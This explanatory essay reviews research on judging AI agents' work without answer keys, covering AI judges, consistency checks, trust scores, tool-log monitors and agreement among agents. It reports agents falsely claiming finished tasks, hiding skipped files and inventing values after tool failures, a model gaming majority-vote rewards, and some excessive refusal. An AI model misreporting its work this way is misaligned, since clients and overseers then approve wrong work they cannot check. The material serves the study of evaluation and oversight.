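When an agent's job is to do something rather than answer a question, the client may learn the result only from the agent's closing message. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents report a finished task when the record shows otherwise, which the paper calls a false success. In one case, an airline agent told a customer that it had updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database contained neither change.

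Most of the data came from tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service in which a program compares the final state of a database with the state the task required. Of the 9,876 runs Advani collected from eight families of models, 1,730 failed. False successes made up 45% of the failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks. In the remaining failures, the agent acknowledged the problem or its closing message was ambiguous. Because most runs succeeded, false successes were only about 6% of all runs, but they are the cases in which a client who relies on the closing message would approve wrong work.

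In a third set of tasks, on telecom support, false successes made up only 3% of failures. The simulated customer in these tasks could verify the state of things independently. This suggests that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can check, but as Advani acknowledges, it is weak evidence that checking is the cause. Only one domain allowed such checks, it had only 15 false successes, and its tasks also differed from the others in other ways.

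Advani found a higher share in AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated personal apps and then record "success" or "fail" in a database. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded verdict, the agent had written "success". These runs used older models such as GPT-4o. Advani left out two agent designs that always record success when they finish, so the figure covers only agents that could report failure.

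Recent models still overstate their work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review collections of files. The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed in its final report to have covered everything or didn't mention the gap. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed to have done a full review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

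Agents sometimes make false reports when a software tool they use to look things up, such as a database query, returns nothing usable. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) built a test in which the tool always fails. For instance, an agent might have to report an account balance but receive only garbled characters. The main model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave a value that the tool had not supplied, or invented an excuse for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on its instructions.

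The misreporting rate depended mostly on whether the tool indicated that it had failed. The model almost always reported the failure when the tool returned an error message, but it misreported the result in up to 45% of cases when the tool returned the status "ok" with the value blacked out. Across 5,111 responses, the model gave a doubtful value with a caveat only once. These errors were stated confidently, so a client would see what looked like an ordinary balance.

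A short addition to the instructions cut the rate of false reports from 14.1% to 0.87%. It required the model to state, before its answer, whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed. The rate also fell, though less sharply, when Sethi and colleagues added the same text to the standard instructions of three popular agent frameworks. A provider can therefore prevent many of these errors with almost no effort, but it has little reason to if its clients rate an invented balance above an admission that the lookup failed.

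In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) documents 22 failures over eight weeks that raised no usable alarm in Wu's own personal assistant, a system of about 40 scheduled jobs. In four of them, the system turned an internal fault into false but believable content, which Wu calls a "fail-plausible" failure. Once, a logging bug put error messages into a file meant for news. A language model read them and wrote an analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which the system sent to the user as a routine digest.

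More than 4,000 automated tests had missed these faults. A person reading the output found about 70% of the 22 failures, which is encouraging for human raters, but this reader owned the system and knew what its reports should look like. The count also leaves out any failure that nobody has noticed yet. The known failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, so a client who rates each job on delivery would have approved most of the faulty work long before anyone found the problem.

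### AI judges on false success

Advani also tested whether AI judges could detect the false successes, using a measure called AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that the judge considers a randomly chosen false success more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen genuine success. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1.

Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged 295 customer-service runs under several sets of instructions. Some sets included a checklist, some asked for a step-by-step review, and some left out the agent's closing message. The best combination of model and instructions scored 0.64. Giving judges the full task specification, which even the agents had not seen, did not raise the best score. On AppWorld, judges saw only a list of the agent's actions and had to distinguish runs where the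 agent falsely claimed success from runs where it admitted failure. The best score there was 0.54.

Advani attributes this to the wording of the closing messages. Judges gave runs with confident wording a much lower failure score than runs with an admission of failure, whatever had actually happened. However, Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested a similar idea on code by randomly varying whether judges saw the agent's final message along with its proposed fix. Seeing the message did not make them accept more failed fixes. Perhaps confident wording matters less when judges can read the work itself, as with code, than when the message is most of what they can read.

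Simple statistical detectors did much better than the judges in Advani's study. One counted the words and word pairs in the closing message and reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks not used to train it. Another used the sequence of actions in AppWorld and reached 0.95. When each method could flag 10% of customer-service runs for human review, the detector caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. About half of the detector's flags were false alarms.

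The detectors therefore found useful information in the same records the judges had failed on, because Advani had trained them on outcome labels, which clients lack when nobody can check the work. Detectors trained on airline tasks also scored at most 0.70 on retail tasks, and vice versa, and needed 50 to 100 labelled examples of each type to recover. *CatchBench* (2026) compared methods for detecting failed runs on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, and none reached 0.70.

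### Newer judges

The judges in Advani's study are no longer the strongest available. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports results for recorded agent runs that imply an AUROC of about 0.92 for GPT-5.6 with reasoning and 0.93 for Claude Opus. Better models explain some of the difference, but the two tests also contain different kinds of failure. Advani selected runs in which the agent claimed success, while an ordinary collection includes many runs in which the agent got stuck or gave up.

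In the same test, the judges' performance also varied widely with the type of error. The test used F1 scores, which range from 0 to 100% and are high only if a judge catches most of the real cases and raises few false alarms. The judges scored 84% to 90% at noticing that an agent was repeating itself. The language-model judges scored only 27% to 34% at noticing unwanted side effects, although the sample contained only 19 of these.

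Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHorizon*, measured a and b almost directly for long computer tasks. They asked people to write pairs of similar instructions and record themselves carrying out each one. Swapping the two recordings then produced competent work that did not match its instruction. In one example, the instruction asked for a logo with a triangle, and the recording showed someone drawing a pentagon, then colouring and exporting it correctly. On the harder part of the collection, the judges approved these shares of recordings:

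| Judge | Correct work approved (a) | Mismatched work approved (b) | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with tools | 71.8% | 10.0% | 61.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, without tools | 93.8% | 38.5% | 55.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with tools | 76.7% | 24.6% | 52.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, without tools | 95.2% | 56.1% | 39.1 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, with tools | 70.5% | 71.8% | −1.3 |

The tools let a judge search through the screenshots instead of receiving them all at once. Lù and colleagues selected these tasks because three other models often misjudged them, and most judges did far better on the easier ones. Still, the judges differ too much for their scores to be compared. If a provider were right 80% of the time, GPT-5.5 would approve 59% of its work and the larger Qwen model would approve 87%. Gemma's approvals would not help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

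A strict judge can be less informative than a lenient one. Without tools, GPT-5.5 approved only 19.3% of the mismatched recordings, about half as many as Qwen 3.6 27B, but it also rejected 43.6% of the correct ones. Its approval rate was therefore 37.1 points higher for correct recordings than for mismatched ones, compared with 55.3 points for Qwen. A client that compared them only by how rarely they approved bad work would choose GPT-5.5, the less informative judge.

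Li observed a reversal like the one between the plain and polished providers. One customer-service agent succeeded nine percentage points more often than another, but one judge ranked it lower, penalising it for a procedural habit that did not affect the official outcome.

In coding tasks, judges approved wrong work more often when it came from a more capable agent. Li compared failed fixes for the same problems, so the pattern isn't merely due to stronger agents failing on harder problems. A second set of agents, tested on the same problems, showed the same pattern. The gap between a and b narrowed as the agents improved. A likely reason is that a more capable agent's mistakes look more like correct work. If so, judges will have to improve along with agents to keep b constant.

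### Biases that judges share with providers

According to the studies Li reviews, AI judges can favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, and text that is predictable to them. Fluent prose is usually predictable, so a well-written wrong answer may receive a higher rating.

AI judges also tend to favour the output of models like themselves. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the medical literature, describes a more serious problem. A judge and a provider from the same model family may both lack the knowledge needed to recognise a given error, so the judge gives the wrong answer a high score even without favouritism. The review also found judges unreliable at detecting invented facts in summaries of clinical documents. As with contract summaries, a reader needs the original to see what is wrong.

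Giving an AI judge the right answer may not fix this. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often fail to follow a supplied reference answer if it conflicts with what they learned in training. The references in the experiment were deliberately false, so ignoring them was partly reasonable. But the same habit would be harmful when the reference is right and the judge is wrong, for example because the facts have changed since its training.

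### Where errors pass unnoticed

The value of b depends largely on whether an error shows in what the rater sees. Phone tasks are a favourable case because an unsent message or a wrong alarm time is usually visible on the screen. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) showed judges screenshots of agents operating smartphone apps, and the best judge agreed with human verdicts 90.9% of the time. The human raters had agreed with each other in 88.4% of comparisons before discussing their differences, so judges had little room to do better.

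At the other extreme, the result looks normal but the agent made a mistake in reaching it. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested judges on runs in which the agent had used the wrong tool. A judge that looked only at outcomes flagged 34% of these runs, but it also flagged 33% of runs with no fault, so its verdicts were almost useless for detecting this error. A judge that checked each step caught every wrong tool with no false alarms. A smaller model using the same step-by-step method flagged every run with a wrong tool, but also every clean run. Seeing the agent's steps helps a rater that can interpret them, although a contract summary may contain an error that no record of tool use would reveal.

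Summaries, advice, research and analysis generally resemble the unfavourable case, because the text around an error can still read well. For these tasks b is probably high, but the studies don't show how high. Researchers can measure b only if they can establish which outputs are wrong, so nearly all the available figures come from tasks that someone could check. Whatever made checking possible, such as a database or a known answer, often also helps raters notice errors. For work that nobody can check, b may therefore be higher than any figure here.

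### The cost of admitting failure

In the approval model, every output is either correct or wrong. But a provider can also say that it could not do the job, which spares the client a confident error. The results from Nahar and colleagues show how admitting this might affect the provider's reputation.

Suppose a careful provider receives 100 questions, answers 80 correctly and refuses the other 20. Using the ratings from the groups that saw the most refusals, its average satisfaction score would be about 3.24 if it gave no reasons for refusing and 3.30 if it did. If it had answered those 20 questions wrongly instead, it would have scored about 3.62. A provider that answered all 100 questions and got 60 wrong would score 3.30, matching or beating the careful provider with half as many correct answers. This assumes that people would give the same ratings if the mix of responses were different,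 which the experiment did not test.

AI judges could add to the penalty for admitting failure. In Advani's study, when one agent had falsely claimed success and another had admitted failure, the judges gave the worse verdict to the honest agent in roughly 70% to 82% of comparisons. They were right that the honest agent had failed, but the other agent had also failed and had misled its client.

Models differ enough in how openly they report failures for this to affect rankings. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 disclosed the gap in 41% of its incomplete reviews, and GPT-5.6-luna in 4%. Among the customer-service failures that Advani examined, the share of false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. For the same number of failures, some providers would therefore collect many more undeserved approvals than others. These figures cover only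 failed or incomplete work, so they do not show which model is more reliable overall.

Clients have good reason to rate refusals poorly, since a refusal leaves them without the work they wanted. Some models also refuse far too often. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which a version of Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of invented answers but declined more than half of the questions it should have been able to answer. A rating system should discourage excessive refusals while still treating a refusal as better than a harmful error. Doing both requires identifying which answers are wrong.

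## Can checking messages for consistency expose a wrong answer?

A client that cannot judge an answer can still notice when two statements cannot both be true. If one paragraph of a contract summary makes the supplier liable for fire damage and another makes the customer solely liable, the summary contains an error. Message consistency is the absence of such contradictions, either within an agent's messages or between them and other messages or records. Software can often look for contradictions with little effort, so consistency is an attractive basis for trust scores when outcome labels are missing.

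If statements contradict each other, at least one of them is false, but the contradiction does not show which. Consistent statements may all be true or all be false. For example, "The customer pays for fire damage" is consistent with "the customer should therefore insure the warehouse", whether or not the customer is actually liable.

### Five comparisons

What a check can expose depends on what it compares:

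| Comparison | What a contradiction proves | What may still be wrong without one |
|---|---|---|
| Statements within one message | The message contains a false statement, though perhaps a minor one | Every statement may follow from the same mistake |
| Repeated answers to one question | At least one answer is wrong, though perhaps not the one the client received | The model may make the same mistake every time |
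| One agent's messages over time | At least one is wrong, unless the facts changed in between | Later messages may build on an early mistake |
| Messages from different agents | At least one agent is wrong | The agents may have copied each other or made the same error |
| A message and an independent record, such as a source document or tool log | The message or the record is wrong | The record may be incomplete |

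Suppose that in Mittal's example the supplier must cover the customer's losses, but the provider's summary swaps the two companies throughout. Because the swap is the same in every clause, the summary doesn't contradict itself. Repeated answers will also match if the model misreads the contract the same way each time. A random error would be easier to catch, since some answers would identify the parties correctly. If the client asks a week later who pays if the warehouse burns down, the provider may work from its own summary and name the customer, which is wrong but consistent with its earlier messages.

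Comparing agents' answers does not always expose an error. An agent given the first provider's summary will repeat the swap. An agent that reads the contract itself might also make it, since models can share errors. If a second agent reads the contract and names the supplier instead, the client learns that one of the agents is wrong but not which.

Comparing the summary with the contract can show whether it is correct, but somebody must find and understand the clause, which is the work the client hoped to avoid. A simple program that checked only whether the summary's names, dates and sums appear in the contract would pass the swapped version, because they all do.

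### What a passed check is worth

Suppose 70% of a provider's summaries are correct, and a consistency check passes 95% of the correct ones and 80% of the wrong ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a summary is correct after each result:

after a pass: (0.95 × 0.70) / (0.95 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.30) = 0.665 / 0.905 ≈ 0.73

after a failure: (0.05 × 0.70) / (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30) = 0.035 / 0.095 ≈ 0.37.

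Passing the consistency check barely changes the client's estimate of the chance that a summary is correct, while failing it roughly halves that estimate. But only 95 of 1,000 summaries fail, and these include just 60 of the 300 wrong ones.

Running more checks helps only if they catch different errors. Suppose five checks had these pass rates. If their results were independent among correct summaries and among wrong ones, passing all five would raise the probability that a summary is correct to about 0.85. If the same summaries passed every check, the probability would stay at 0.73. The swapped summary suggests that checks are often closer to the second case, because one misreading can pass several of them.

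A registry could record passed checks instead of satisfaction ratings. The pass rates would then replace a and b in the approval formula. Distinguishing a provider that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time would take about 1,500 checks per provider, slightly more than with satisfaction ratings at a = 0.9 and b = 0.7.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured such pass rates for GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They took questions from finance exams and company reports and produced variants of each, for example by rewording it, translating it or reordering the answer options. They then compared how consistent the models' answers were with whether they were right:

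| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent (score of at least 0.8) | 19,579 | 1,213 |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 |

The check therefore passed 92.5% of correct answers and 60.2% of wrong ones. It was more informative than the hypothetical check, and about 530 results per provider would distinguish the 80% and 60% providers. Keeping only consistent answers cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but most of the errors remained. In 77.7% of the consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant.

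When Zhang and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.8 to perfect consistency, consistent errors fell only slightly, from 5.24% to 5.05% of all results.

### Wrong answers that do not change

Asking a question repeatedly can expose errors because a model with no firm basis for an answer often gives a different one each time. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found some support for this in a test of a language model that runs on Apple devices. A classifier that used only features visible to the user could not distinguish the model's confident errors from its confident correct answers. The paper also compared several warning signals that take little compute, and only the consistency of five repeated answers worked robustly on both trivia and arithmetic problems.

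The method fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's standard answer and 15 further samples all have the same wrong meaning. They tested a detector that groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, its AUROC was 0.88 for errors that varied between samples but 0.46 for self-consistent ones, slightly worse than guessing. Correct answers sometimes vary a little, so an error that never varies can look more reliable than a correct answer.

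Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from one answer to the next, but their self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Tan and colleagues studied models with up to 72 billion parameters, released before most models reasoned at length, so the trend may not hold for today's strongest models.

A model can also answer consistently and still often be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that participants in a graduate course had collected from versions of GPT-4.1, with 50 samples per question in each run. In 77% of cases on a set of difficult science questions, the full model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Agreement correlated with correctness for every model and benchmark, but only weakly to moderately. Part of the agreement came from a bias toward options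 in certain positions, which would repeat across samples whatever the question.

Unlike many newer models, GPT-4.1 does not reason at length before answering. To isolate the effect of reasoning, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without it. Reasoning made wrong answers more alike in all ten comparisons. For example, on one mathematics benchmark, two wrong answers by the larger model to the same problem matched 49% of the time with reasoning and 30% without.

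Reasoning also made the models wrong less often. Problems they got right in fewer than half of the attempts became 2.7 times rarer on average. Althoubi found that the two changes had roughly offsetting effects on how much a majority vote over repeated answers helped. A client of a reasoning model will therefore see fewer errors, but asking again is less likely to expose the ones that remain.

Consistency over time has a similar weakness. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked each of ten models to produce something with a stated property, such as a valid example of a concept, and then to judge whether the result had that property. Models whose answers were more consistent tended to reproduce more of the mistakes that physicians had confirmed in medical conversations, even after adjustment for the models' scores on a medical exam.

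This pattern comes from comparing only ten models. Within a single model, consistency on a medical concept did not predict mistakes on that concept. Mancoridis and Hitzig also acknowledge that some models may tend to say yes, which would make them look consistent. Even so, the result gives clients no reason to prefer a provider that stands by its earlier work.

### Agoran's trust score

Agoran is an experimental marketplace in which AI agents negotiate over capacity in a mobile network. One agent might represent a video service that wants high speed, and another a factory whose robots need fast responses. An optimiser proposes three ways of dividing the capacity, each agent chooses one and explains its choice, and a mediator recommends a compromise. Chatzistefanidis, Nikaein and colleagues (2025), in *Agoran*, score each agent's choice and explanation with a formula:

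T = 0.15S + 0.85C.

S is called satisfaction, but it is not a client's rating. It starts at 1 and loses up to a third for each of three faults: choosing an offer that is not on the list, falling short of the agent's stated aims, and disagreeing with the mediator. C measures the coherence of the explanation:

C = 0.8F + 0.1L + 0.1E.

F is the accuracy of the explanation's numerical claims, such as the speed an offer provides. A program compares these claims with the true values. L measures logical consistency. It falls when the program detects conflicting claims and rises when the agent mentions its goals or uses words such as "because" and "therefore". E rises with technical vocabulary, varied wording and readable sentences.

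Multiplying the weights gives F 68% of the trust score, L and E together 17%, and agreement with the mediator 5%. Most of the score therefore comes from comparing claims with an independent record. This is a considerable strength, but it is possible only because the network's speeds and costs are known.

The program calculates F by averaging the accuracy of all the claims and then subtracting 0.1 for each one that is more than 15% off. One claim that is 20% off gives an F of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, but ten such claims give 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, which the formula raises to 0. An agent that is sometimes inaccurate can therefore protect its score by stating fewer numbers.

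If a client applied this formula to the contract summary, the swapped version could score very well, because the coherence score doesn't test who owes what to whom. That version's sums and dates might all be right, it would contain no contradiction, and fluent legal prose would help its scores for L and E.

Chatzistefanidis and colleagues had true values for the numerical claims, but they did not test the overall score against labels showing which agents had made good decisions. They used the score to compare eight language models on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4.1 came first with 4.83, and a small Llama model they had trained on example negotiations came last with 2.05. The small model scored 5 for satisfaction but only 1.53 for coherence, so a model could make valid, agreeable choices and still explain them poorly. In a separate experiment, three people rated the quality of the models' negotiations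 and ranked the same small model fifth of eight.

### A-Trust

A-Trust uses the internal activity of a language model reading a message to estimate whether the message is trustworthy. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation to define six dimensions of trust: factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, freedom from bias, clarity and quality of language.

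A language model's attention heads assign weights to tokens, or pieces of text, that determine how much each token influences the next step of processing. A-Trust gives Llama 3.1 8B the task description, the earlier conversation and the new message. For each head, it takes the geometric mean of the weights from the last token to the message's tokens. The model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so averaging over the layers leaves 32 numbers per message.

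A separate logistic regression for each of the six dimensions turns these numbers into the probability that the message violates that dimension. The system rejects a message if any probability exceeds its threshold.

He and colleagues assembled more than 20,000 messages, some sound and the others with a known fault. They normally trained each regression on 1,500 messages that violated its dimension and an equal number that did not. The factual errors came from FEVER, a public collection of true and false claims, and the biased messages from StereoSet, a collection of stereotypes. GPT-4o wrote the messages for the other four dimensions, each with one deliberate fault. At the chosen thresholds, the results for facts and logic were:

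| Dimension | Violations flagged | Other messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 91% | 33% |
| Logical consistency | 95% | 9% |

Factual accuracy had the most false alarms of the six dimensions, so the system sends uncertain cases to another model that can search the web. That may work for public facts like those in FEVER, but a web search will not find a private contract.

The researchers also tested the whole system against attacks that planted harmful or misleading messages in conversations between agents. The system detected 77% to 90% of the malicious messages, depending on the task, the attack and how the agents were connected. It also kept a record for each agent and removed any that had more than 80% of its messages flagged over the latest 20 questions. This simple reputation system needs no client ratings, and it caught every attacker without removing any honest agents.

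These labels identify messages that someone made faulty on purpose, so they do not show how well A-Trust detects honest mistakes. In tests without attacks, the agents answered 40% to 42% of physics questions wrong without A-Trust and 42% to 44% wrong with it. This is an indirect test, because removing a bad message does not supply a good one, but filtering messages clearly did not make the agents' ordinary answers more accurate. A provider that makes honest mistakes 40% of the time could stay well below the 80% limit for removal.

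### Comparing answers with a tool log

For agents that use software tools, the most promising check is to compare their reports with an independent record. This can expose a false claim of success, such as a reported refund that does not appear in the database. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested the limits of this check when the tools themselves fail. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and deliberately introduced faults such as denied access or missing data. They knew the correct results, so they could label each final answer.

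In 2,100 runs with a planned fault, agents gave confident but wrong or unsupported answers in 6% (DeepSeek-V4) to 26% (Llama 3.1 8B) of runs. The type of fault mattered more than the model. When the system denied permission to read a file, agents usually admitted failure and fabricated an answer in only 15% of runs, compared with 38% when a tool returned partial data that looked complete. In one case, an agent received only half of the rows, added them up, and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

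Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor, a second program that compares the agent's answer with its tool outputs. The monitor extracts the main values in the answer and flags the answer if none of them appears in any output. For sums, averages and counts, it repeats the calculation. A language model also checks for problems after a visible error and checks that the agent has answered the right question. If the monitor flags the final answer, the agent can revise it once.

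Across the four agents, the monitor, which compared specific values with a log, reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs and raised correct results from 45.6% to 56.3%. An early version, which asked a language model to judge whether the answer was fabricated, was less useful. Of its 118 objections, 46 concerned wrong answers and 39 concerned correct ones.

The monitor helped much less with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The $32,000 total is the correct sum of the rows in the log, so it matches the log. In most of these runs the monitor never acted, because it starts supervising only after a visible error and the tool had reported none. Likewise, if a search tool retrieves the main agreement but misses a later amendment that reverses the indemnity, the contract summary can match the retrieved text exactly and still be wrong.

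### False alarms and honest corrections

Consistency checks can also penalise good work. If the provider rereads the contract a day later, discovers the swap and tells the client, its new message contradicts the old one, so a score based on consistency over time falls. The provider would have kept a perfect score by saying nothing. The registry could exempt messages marked as corrections, but then a provider that keeps changing its mind could mark every reversal as one.

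Differences in wording also cause false alarms. "The supplier shall hold the customer harmless" and "the supplier must cover the customer's losses" mean much the same but share few words. A check that compares words could flag these yet miss the swapped summary, which uses nearly all the same words as the correct one but means the opposite. A useful check must therefore compare meanings. Tan and colleagues had a language model judge whether each answer implied the other. This handles paraphrases better, but the added model can also make mistakes.

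Even when answers are easy to compare, many inconsistencies are false alarms. Zhang and colleagues tested exam questions whose answers were mostly letters or numbers, and rewording or otherwise varying a question could still change a model's answer when the original was right. A client that rejected every inconsistent result in their table would discard 1,577 correct results to remove 801 wrong ones.

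### Training agents to be consistent

If consistency earns a better score, operators have a reason to train their models to be consistent. Some developers already do something similar when they lack correct answers to train on. They sample many answers to a question, treat the most common one as correct and reward the model for giving it. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proof that, under its assumptions, this training pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

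*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the resulting feedback loop. A wrong answer that wins the vote is rewarded, which makes it more common in the next round and increases its majority. The paper proposes giving more weight to answers that a software tool can verify, but this again requires work that a tool can check. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports a training run in which agreement among a model's answers to competition mathematics problems rose much faster under voting than under training with the correct answers, without a matching gain in accuracy.

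*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an extreme case. A small Qwen model trained by majority vote on science questions learned to give 0 as its final answer to every question. In one example, its written reasoning reached the correct mass of sugar, 68.4 grams, but it still answered 0. It received the full reward because all its answers agreed.

Majority-vote training does not always fail like this. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) attributes its success or failure as a replacement for training on verified answers to whether the errors in the rewards share a common direction across a batch of questions. Scattered errors can largely cancel out, but errors that share a direction add up. If a model habitually swapped the parties in indemnity clauses, its errors would be of the shared kind, and training for consistency could make the habit permanent.

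## Can agreement among agents replace an answer key?

A client can ask several agents the same question and take the majority answer. Suppose three agents answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. A registry could use the majority answer in place of an outcome label and rate each agent by how often it matches.

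This gain depends on the agents failing on different questions. Suppose instead that half of each agent's errors fall on the same 10% of questions, where all three give the same wrong answer. On the other 90%, each agent errs independently one time in nine, and the majority is right 96.6% of the time. Overall, the majority is right 0.9 × 0.966 = 86.9% of the time. If the agents share all their errors, a vote is no better than a single agent:

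| Agents' errors | Majority of three is right | Majority of nine is right | Unanimous answers from three that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 89.6% | 98.0% | 1.5% |
| Half shared | 86.9% | 89.9% | 13.8% |
| All shared | 80% | 80% | 20% |

Adding agents removes only the errors they do not share. If three agents share half of their errors, this lowers the accuracy of their vote by less than three percentage points, but it makes a unanimous answer about nine times as likely to be wrong.

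### The agent that is right alone

Shared errors can do more damage to reputations than to the vote itself. Suppose four agents misread the same 20 of 100 contracts in the same way and read the rest correctly. A fifth agent reads those 20 correctly but misreads 5 of the other 80, so it is right 95% of the time, compared with 80% for each of the others.

The fifth agent matches the majority on only 75 of the 100 contracts, while each of the others matches it on all 100. Under the Beta formula, the fifth agent scores 76/102 = 0.75 and the others score 101/102 = 0.99, even though the fifth is the best agent. Twenty of its 25 apparent failures are correct answers. It could raise its score to 0.99 by copying the others.

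A single AI judge causes a similar distortion. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for grading other models. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted any mistake it had also made. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed.

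### Estimating accuracy without labels

In 1979 A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a more sophisticated way to use agreement, which estimates how accurate each rater is when nobody knows the right answers. Their method gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often that rater gives each possible answer when a particular answer is correct. It then works in a loop:

1. Guess the correct answer to each question, for example by majority vote.
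2. Treat the guesses as true and estimate every rater's table.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each answer, so that raters who seem accurate count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

A simplified case shows why this can work. Suppose three agents answer yes-or-no questions and are equally accurate whichever answer is correct. For each agent, let d be twice its accuracy minus 1, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. If errors are independent, then for any two agents

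2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = d₁ × d₂.

Three agents form three pairs, which is enough to work out three accuracies. Suppose agents 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 66%, and 2 and 3 agree 62%. The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so

d₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

Therefore d₁ is 0.8 and agent 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for agent 2 and 70% for agent 3, although nobody has checked any answers.

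The square root could also be −0.8, which would make the agents right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. These accuracies produce the same agreement, so the data cannot rule them out. The method must also assume that agents are generally better than chance. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method to combine labels from two language models. It built in a preference for accurate raters and started the loop from 400 human labels.

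The other assumption is conditional independence. Once the correct answer is fixed, one agent's mistake must not make another's more likely. Without this, the method mistakes shared errors for accuracy. Suppose agent A is right 90% of the time, and B and C are each right 70% of the time. A's errors are independent of theirs, so A agrees with each of them 66% of the time. The estimates then depend on how often B and C agree with each other:

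| B and C agree | Estimated accuracy of A | Estimated accuracy of B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 58% (independent errors) | 90% | 70% |
| 66% | 78% | 78% |
| 80% | 71% | 89% |
| 100% | 66% | 100% |

If B and C agree with each other more often than either agrees with A, the method ranks both above A, even though A is the better agent. Two copies of the same model under different names could easily agree this often. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) makes the general point that such estimators fail precisely when models share errors.

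### How often models share errors

Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even after adjustment for company and size. As agents improve, they may therefore become less useful as checks on one another.

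The pattern also appears in legal questions, which are closer to the contract example. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to select the right answer.

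Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes a panel is worth. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation c, the formula is

k / (1 + (k − 1)c).

Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the panel equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

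The panel was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as its best member (71.8%). In a simulation, a panel of independent judges with the same individual error patterns was right 94% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method was slightly less accurate than a simple vote on these questions, at 70.7%, and slightly more accurate on another set. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

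One possible explanation is that some questions are hard for everyone. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes that Dawid and Skene's model does not account for difficulty. But Kohli found that difficulty, measured by how much 100 human annotators disagreed, explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel and the simulation. The answer key was those annotators' majority answer, so some of the apparent errors may be defensible readings.

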